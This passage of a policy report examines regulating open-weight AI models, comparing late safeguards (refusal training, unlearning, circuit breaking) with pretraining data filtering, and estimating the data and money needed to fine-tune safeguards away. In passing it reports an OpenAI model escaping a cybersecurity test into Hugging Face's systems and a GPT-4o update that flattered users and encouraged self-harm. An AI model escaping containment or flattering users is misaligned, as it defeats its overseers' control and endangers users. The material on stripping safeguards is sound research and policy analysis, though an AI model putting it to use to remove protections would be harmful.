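# Should Rules for Open-Weight AI Models Require Safety Measures Built In During Pretraining?

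## How open-weight models are trained, and why late safeguards come off

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and change it. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

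Developers usually add safeguards near the end of training, for instance by teaching the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. People who have the weights can remove these safeguards. Some researchers therefore want to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns most of what it knows, so that there is nothing dangerous for anyone to uncover later.

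### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of training in *Olmo 3*. The larger model in the family has 32 billion weights, or parameters.

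A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the real token and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Each adjustment, computed over a large batch of text, is called a step. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode some chemistry without anyone setting out to teach it, because this helps the model predict the next word of a chemistry textbook. Olmo 3 32B went through 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, at about 8 million tokens a step, for a total of nearly 700,000 steps.

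The usual unit for the work involved is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOPs per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the correction. For Olmo 3 32B that gives

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

Some laws use totals of this kind to decide which models they reach.

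The next stage is mid-training, which some papers call annealing. It is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality data. The Olmo team did two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, with extra mathematics, code and question-answering, and merged the resulting models. It then trained the merged model on another 100 billion tokens rich in long documents so that it could handle long inputs. By the same rule of thumb, mid-training and the long-document training together added about 5% to the FLOPs of pretraining. The result is the base model, which the institute or anyone else can build on.

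A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do both. The Olmo team trained the model first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on problems with checkable solutions, reinforcing the attempts that succeeded. Developers generally teach refusal during post-training too.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model alone. The difference in time is smaller. On a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, the 32B model took about 47 days up to the finished base model and about nine more for post-training, but the team spent much of those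 nine days repeating runs to find good settings. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the total cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, using the same loop of predicting, comparing and adjusting. A hospital might fine-tune Olmo 3 on discharge summaries so that it writes better ones. Someone who dislikes the model's refusals can fine-tune it with the same software.

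### Hosted models and published weights

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send in text through a website or a programming interface. The developer can check who its customers are, screen inputs and outputs, ban users, fix faults and take the model down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version, but it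 could not have withdrawn the copies already on other people's machines.

A developer can ship input and output filters with the weights, and well-meaning users may keep them on, but anyone else can switch them off. Only safeguards inside the weights come with the model whether or not the user wants them, so it matters a great deal how hard those are to remove.

The institutions most worried about misuse acknowledge that publishing model weights has benefits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Defenders may also need a model without restrictions. In the summer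 of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform where most developers publish open weights. Hall reports that Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

### Why refusal training and unlearning come off

Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of requests. It does not train the model to lose its knowledge of the underlying biology or chemistry, much of which is also useful for answering harmless questions. Someone who wants the dangerous answers back therefore only has to change the model's response, rather than teach it the subject, which would take a great deal of text. Reversing the refusals takes little training, as did adding them. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to undo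 for anyone with the weights.

Unlearning, a more ambitious method, trains the finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping up its performance on everything else. It targets the knowledge itself, but its durability has mostly been disappointing. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered supposedly unlearned facts without giving the models any new information, which is hard to explain unless the facts were still there. On this account, current methods mainly block direct access to a fact rather than remove it. For a regulator, this means that a model can fail every straightforward question on a subject and still contain knowledge of it.

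Much of the field agrees. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes several earlier studies as showing that modest extra training brings back unlearned knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) likewise describes unlearning as obscuring hazardous knowledge more than removing it.

Removing late safeguards usually takes little extra training. Casper and colleagues reviewed attacks published up to 2025 and found that fine-tuning aimed at removing safeguards had repeatedly undone even the best refusal training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when separate teams attacked the same defences, the longest resistance Casper and colleagues could find was several hundred steps. Olmo 3's pretraining took nearly 700,000 steps, and a fine-tuning step usually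 processes far less text than a pretraining step. The gap in cost is even wider. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The defences that do hold for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Results from 2026 have not overturned this picture. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched for the most harmful settings for each pairing of model and attack. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This condition matters because a model that agrees to everything but no longer makes sense is of little use to a criminal. All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 under its most damaging attack on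 a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests.

That figure comes with a limit on scale, since the 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the leading ones. More importantly for a rule about pretraining, Hossain and colleagues measured whether models still refused and did not set out to test models that lacked the knowledge to comply. Their result is therefore strong evidence against refusal training but provides little evidence about filtering the training data.

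Some evidence suggests that late safeguards can be made more durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents an addition to existing unlearning methods. Among models that had initially forgotten equally well, those with the addition regained less of the lost knowledge after retraining. However, this result comes from the method's own designers, and defences have tended to look much weaker once outsiders attack them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) also argues that there are fundamental limits on one family of defences, those meant to make a model slow to learn from further training. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gave the state of the art for tamper-resistant unlearning as several hundred steps of further training. It also reported that filtering text on biological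 hazards out of the pretraining data had made a model over ten times as resistant as post-training methods had.

Late safeguards still have some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them, and identifies a smaller group of determined people as the concern. But one capable person can remove a safeguard and upload the modified model for unskilled users to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and they note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

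Casper and colleagues also point out that a person holding the weights can undo any safeguard, including filtering, with enough data and fine-tuning. A developer can only hope to make that laborious and expensive, so it is sensible to compare early and late measures by how much labor and money it takes to undo them.

### What open models could do by mid-2026

Fragile safeguards would matter little if open-weight models could do nothing dangerous. The best public evidence on this concerns hacking. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times that of the larger Olmo 3. Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026) reports that the weights were released on 27 July for anyone to download,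 modify and fine-tune.

Four days before that, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the main exercise, a model attacks a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had done so in the institutes' earlier tests, and the best of those succeeded six or seven times in ten.

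In a second test, the models had to write working exploits for 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, which the most capable models achieved on about half the flaws. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They added that success on the simulated network does not translate directly into success against a real company, because the network had no active defenders, set off no alarms and contained a deliberate path for the attacker.

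The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, so an attacker who wanted to use it for hacking had no late safeguard to remove. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and said it had reduced the model's offensive ability before publishing the weights.

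The gap between open and closed models determines how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026 AISI estimated the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI trusts the network comparison less because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underrated the open models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. The estimate covers only hacking and does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5,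 made in April 2026.

### Four forms a requirement could take

Hedlin argues that an American ban on publishing capable weights would be a mistake, since it would leave the world's users with Chinese models and take away the chance to spread better safeguards through American ones. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable ones. A requirement to build safety in during pretraining would let publication continue but change what developers publish. The requirement would need careful wording, because a developer could satisfy a law that asked only for "reasonable safeguards" with refusal training, which a few dozen steps of further training might undo.

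Such a requirement could take four forms. The sample clauses below are illustrations and come from no actual statute.

A process rule prescribes a step in development. For example, a rule might say that before pretraining a model whose weights it intends to publish, a developer must remove from the training data documents that give specialist help in making biological weapons. The developer complies by carrying out the step, whether or not the finished model resists misuse. The developer also has to filter before the long and expensive part of training begins, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do.

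An outcome rule prescribes a result and leaves the method to the developer. The natural result to prescribe is a minimum amount of data, computation or money that someone would need to bring a safeguarded model back to the ability of an unsafeguarded one. Because no regulator wants laboratories openly testing whether a model can help to build a weapon, they would probably measure this with a proxy test, a harmless test whose score stands in for the dangerous ability. Under such a rule, a developer could publish a model's weights only if an accredited laboratory found that recovering the ability measured by the designated proxy test took more than a set amount of these resources. Accreditation matters because designers report far more resistance for their own defences than outside attackers find.

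A disclosure rule requires developers to publish or report what they did and what they measured, but doesn't require any particular safeguard or test. Such a rule might read: *A developer that publishes a model's weights must publish with them an account of any filtering of the training data and the results of any tampering tests.* A developer that ran no tests could comply with this clause by saying so. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. They knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

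A safe harbour is legal protection for developers that choose to meet a stated standard. *A developer that filtered its training data and measured recovery cost according to the standard is not liable for harm that others cause with modified copies of the model.* This protection matters only to developers that expect to face liability without it.

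## How filtering the training data keeps knowledge out of a model

The sample process rule would require developers to remove certain documents before pretraining. A model that never receives a passage on growing a dangerous virus isn't trained to reproduce it, but it might still reconstruct the content from related documents that remain. Only experiments can show how often that happens, and each one requires training at least two models from scratch, one with the filter and one without.

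*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment and documents its filter more fully than any company has. The researchers, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and the University of Oxford, first released their results in August 2025. As a proxy test they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions. Specialists wrote the questions to cover harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones, in subjects such as virology and the engineering of viral genomes. The researchers aimed to produce a model that would fail this test but do as well as before on everything else.

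### Two stages of sorting

In the first stage, a simple program searches every document for 6,178 terms. To build the list, the team had a language model read 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to the test and pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled collection were in the relevant papers. The list includes "filoviruses", the family to which Ebola belongs, but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Documents with fewer than two of the terms, which made up 91.58% of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining set, go straight into the training data.

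A word list cannot distinguish a laboratory protocol from a public health leaflet, so the second stage is a classifier, a small language model trained to separate unwanted documents from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 labelled documents. The expert labels covered only scientific papers, but dangerous explanations on the web might take other forms, so the team also had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier estimates the probability that each document is unwanted, and the filter removes those above a chosen threshold.

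The team illustrates the process with three short texts. A sentence about Albert Camus contains no listed term and passes at the first stage. "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens" contains the listed word "pathogens" and goes to the classifier, which gives it a low probability, so it stays. A text that begins "The steps needed to create a pathogen include" also goes to the classifier, but its probability is above the threshold, so the filter removes it. These examples are simplified, since the real filter sends a document to the classifier only if it contains at least two listed terms.

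Running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, but O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier sparingly in their main experiments. Their strong filter uses only the word list and drops every document with two or more listed terms, so it would remove even a leaflet on coughs that mentioned an inactivated vaccine. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. Their weak filter is identical during pretraining but adds the classifier for mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. To keep the share of science in the mid-training data about the same, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared.

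### What the filtered models could no longer answer

The team trained each 6.9-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. The models had the same design and training settings and differed only in their data, so a difference in their scores is good evidence of what the filter did. The table also includes a third filtered model, for which the team used the classifier in both stages of training.

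| Model | Biology proxy test, multiple choice | Biology proxy test, fill-in | MMLU (general exam) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | |

On the fill-in version of the biology test, all three filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Filtering barely affected general ability. The strong filter lowered scores by half a point on average and by 1.7 points on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. In EleutherAI's companion post, *Deep Ignorance*, the team calls the weak filter its most effective setup.

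The weak filter seems to have done no measurable harm to the model's general ability. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one, but almost all of that gain comes from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. O'Brien and colleagues report two different LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47% and 52%, so the gain is probably mostly noise.

Even the unfiltered model showed little of the knowledge that the filter was meant to remove. It scored only 11 points above chance on the fill-in test, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used Meta model of similar size, scored 46%. The team had trained its models only until they reached about 50% on the full multiple-choice test, to save computation for more comparisons. The test also covers facts, while making a weapon also takes practical laboratory skill. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence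 that a filter can keep a body of facts out of a small model, but much weaker evidence about a model hundreds of times larger.

The team also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score more than filtering did, while filtering lowered the fill-in score slightly more. The advantage of filtering is that it withstands fine-tuning much longer than circuit breaking does.

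### Why multiple choice and fill-in disagree

The model with the strong filter scored at chance without the answer options and ten points above chance with them. At least part of the gap arises because a model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the answer. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the four options without the question, the models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. The team discarded the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way, and the multiple-choice scores in the table cover the remaining 868.

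In the fill-in version, which researchers call a cloze test, the options never appear in the prompt. The model receives the question alone, and the testing software works out how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation. For an answer $a$ made up of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, following a question $q$, the score is

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

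where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token and $L$ is the length of the answer. Dividing by the length keeps short answers from winning merely because they contain fewer tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model has no chance to compare the options or to rule out the odd one.

Guessing may not explain all ten points. A model with patchy knowledge might also benefit from seeing the options, just as a person who cannot recall a name will often recognize it in a list. O'Brien and colleagues did rule out one other explanation, that the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the model was unfamiliar with the format. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice exercises with biology removed. Both gained about two points on the proxy test, and the gap between them remained.

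An outcome rule therefore has to specify the format of the proxy test. The same model scores 24% on one version and 35% on the other, and a developer free to choose would report the lower score.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens and leave the rest of the document in place. One article in their data describes a greenhouse that saves water, and mentions in passing that its sterile conditions lower the risk of food poisoning from salmonella. A document filter has to either keep the salmonella passage or discard the whole article. If it keeps the passage, a model can still learn from it, because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrase in them.

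Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering a token. In loss masking, the token stays in the text and helps the model predict the words that follow, but the training software skips the adjustment that would teach the model to predict the token itself. In removal, the software skips that adjustment and also replaces the token with a neutral placeholder, so the model never receives it. Removal keeps more knowledge out, but it leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

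Removing individual tokens requires a way to identify them, but hardly any text is labelled word by word. Rathi and Radford found signals inside an existing Google model, Gemma 2, that become active on medical subjects. They used these signals to label a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on that sample. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computer security.

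Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. In one comparison, they trained models with 521 million weights on data after filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

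They express the effect as a slowdown in training:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}.$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. After token removal, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned from its original training. Someone who later teaches it medicine by fine-tuning does not have to repeat that training 7,000 times.

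Ordinary tests gave similar results. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, while scores in less related subjects stayed about the same. When asked open questions about health, the models with token filtering produced sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They were also easy to train to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with token removal declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model with document filtering had trouble distinguishing medical questions from ordinary ones and refused many ordinary requests.

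The slowdown grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for filtering the data of much larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, and tests on models of 1.8 billion weights cannot show whether it would.

### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic ran its own experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, the filter removed a third of what the model had above chance:

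$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed half of the above-chance score on their multiple-choice questions, although the two teams used different questions and models. Chen and colleagues did not run a fill-in version, so some of the remaining score may come from guessing. They also left fine-tuning for future work.

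The most useful finding for a regulator is how well different kinds of classifier identify harmful documents. Chen and colleagues built six kinds and tested most of them on artificial documents, made by having a model answer harmful and harmless questions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. The best classifier, a large model given written instructions on what to look for, scored 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second at 0.94.

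The large model was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the team used it as a second check on documents that the small classifier had flagged. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked, but models pretrained on the doubly checked data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models pretrained with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that the combined filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. If so, a process rule that certified filters by their scores on a test set could approve one that doesn't work.

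OpenAI's experience was less favourable. OpenAI reports that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, using filters it had already built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut in biology data. They gave o4-mini the same training against refusals so that refusals would not distort the comparison. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

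O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, calls these "OpenAI's negative results" and finds them hard to reconcile with the positive ones from his own team and Anthropic. The difference in method may explain much of the discrepancy, because a fact that appears in dozens of papers will usually survive when a dataset is halved. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways that could have hidden an effect. The comparison is decent evidence that removing some biology data does little, but weak evidence about the effect of removing a subject thoroughly.

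OpenAI filtered its pretraining data, so it would probably have satisfied a process rule that required filtering but didn't specify how thorough the filtering had to be. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or what difference this made. A disclosure rule could require developers to report these details.

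### Models of proteins and genomes

Some open-weight models work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, and the patterns it picks up help scientists predict how a protein folds or what a mutation does to it. The same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Filtering is simpler here in one respect, because databases already record which organism each protein comes from, so developers can find the viral ones without a word list or a classifier.

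Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a popular model family. They trained some models on the full data and others on data that had gone through one of four filters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

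Before any fine-tuning, the filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at filling in hidden letters in viral proteins, and the gap widened with each increase in model size. On other proteins, filtering changed the average error by less than 0.01 at every size. At 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.16 and the narrowest by 0.10. The broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest to get that extra effect, but this did little harm to performance on other proteins.

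The gap grows because unfiltered models improve more with size on viral proteins, as tests of predicting the effects of mutations show. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well a model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without any viral proteins. On non-viral proteins the two groups improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. The small filtered models looked no worse than unfiltered ones of the same size mainly because the small unfiltered models were poor at viral proteins too. Filtering caused a statistically significant drop on viral mutations only in models with at least 650 million weights.

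The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the lost performance. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, they were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation predictions had worsened. For the influenza family, the change was close to zero. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so they had the most performance to lose there. A regulator who looked only at the average for all viruses could easily overestimate how much the filter had weakened the model on influenza. The team also trained each model only once, so the exact size of the differences is somewhat uncertain. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance with little compute.

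Developers of biological models already use this safeguard. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins, and its predictions for viral mutations became substantially worse with little loss elsewhere. The evidence for Evo 2 is more mixed. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that the model's internal signals still carry some information about viral mutations, though too little to be reliable.

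### Where to set the threshold

Unless a database label settles whether to remove a document, a filter strict enough to catch more dangerous documents will also remove more legitimate science. The word list of O'Brien and colleagues is very strict. In one test, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught were relevant. About a third of the test documents were relevant. Such documents are far rarer on the web, so the share of removals that were needless must have been higher in the real training data.

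Another of the team's filters used the classifier as a second stage after the word list, with a threshold of 0.5, so it removed a document only if the classifier rated some part of it as more likely relevant than not. This filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, while the word list alone removed 8.42%. By the classifier's estimate, then, roughly eight in nine of the documents the list removed, or about 30 million, were probably harmless. For the weak filter, the team set the threshold at 0.0105, so a probability of just over 1% was enough to remove a document from mid-training.

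O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much, and their models' general scores hardly fell. EleutherAI concludes that removing too little is the more common worry. That may be right for general ability, but the word list also contains "elvitegravir", an HIV drug, and a term for cancers linked to the human papilloma virus. Losing documents about either would hardly change a model's score on a general exam, but a doctor or a vaccine researcher might quickly notice the gap. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. They avoided a significant loss by choosing a more moderate threshold, but this left the model with two-thirds of its above-chance score on weapons questions.

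A more accurate classifier makes it easier to choose how much text to remove. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a slight increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold to remove far more text, because a large enough model can learn the legitimate material from what remains. This worked best at larger scales, but the heavier filters lowered performance across the board.

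For some subjects, no threshold may be good enough. In a post on a related method, Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities with both harmful and legitimate uses might be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Even where separation is possible, a law could not simply set one threshold for all classifiers. They calculate probabilities differently, so a threshold of 0.5 on one may be stricter than 0.1 on another. A process rule would have to specify the errors it tolerates, such as the share of dangerous documents that a filter may miss in a sample of real training data. Otherwise the developer would make that choice, and its customers are more likely to complain about missing chemistry knowledge than about a dangerous paper that the filter missed.

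## What it costs to put the filtered knowledge back

A filter controls only what a model learns before its developer publishes the weights. After that, anyone who has the missing documents can fine-tune the model on them. The case for filtering depends on this being much harder than reversing refusal training or unlearning. Researchers have measured the difficulty as the data, computation or money needed for a filtered model to match an unfiltered one. Their estimates, from language models and protein models, differ by a factor of thousands.

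### How far fine-tuning restored the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the expert-labelled papers that go with the biology proxy test. The test questions came from the same papers, so the attacker had nearly ideal training data. They trained on the full collection twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

The model protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's score after only a little of this training. The filtered models also improved but still scored below the unfiltered one at the end. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage over post-training methods, which is consistent with the several hundred steps that outside attackers have needed against the best safeguards added after pretraining.

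In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia articles, which taught them almost nothing about dangerous biology. Circuit breaking still failed, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights, where almost any further training could uncover it, whereas anyone restoring a filtered model has to supply the knowledge.

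Filtering did worse against one attack that alters the model's internal activity while it answers, without any fine-tuning. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but had little effect on their fill-in scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests more than knowledge of biology.

Published accounts differ on whether 305 million tokens fully restored the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues cite it as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. In their companion post, O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one after that much training. O'Brien and colleagues ran the experiment, so their account should count for more. By their account, full recovery under that attack would take more than 305 million tokens.

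Part of the disagreement may come from which score the filtered model is compared with. The post reports that fine-tuning raised the scores of all the models. If that includes the unfiltered one, a filtered model could have matched the unfiltered model's original score and still trailed its new one. Maiwald and colleagues count matching the original score as full recovery in their own experiments. That is probably the better definition for a regulator, who cares what a criminal can get out of the model and has little reason to care how a different model would have responded to the same training.

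### The $50 estimate

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of the attack. The original team had reported that four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. On that basis, a single run that adjusts all the weights would take close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

The rule of thumb of six FLOPs per parameter per token gives a similar answer:

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (305 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

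The same model's original training, on 550 billion tokens, took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, so the attack used about 0.06% of that. To estimate the cost, Maiwald and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at 34% of its top speed of 989 trillion FLOPs a second and rents for $4 an hour. The attack would then take one chip a little over 10 hours and cost just over $40. The speed assumption is cautious, since Meta has measured 38% to 43% when training its own models.

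$50 is a reasonable estimate of the computing cost of that attack, though it may not be enough to recover the filtered knowledge fully. A real attacker would also spend money on failed runs, but even twenty attempts would cost only $1,000.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more for very little money. Casper and colleagues put the cost of running thousands of steps against safeguards added late in training at tens of dollars, so undoing filtering costs almost the same as undoing unlearning. The advantage of filtering must come from the attacker's need for data.

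### Protein models restored for less than $80

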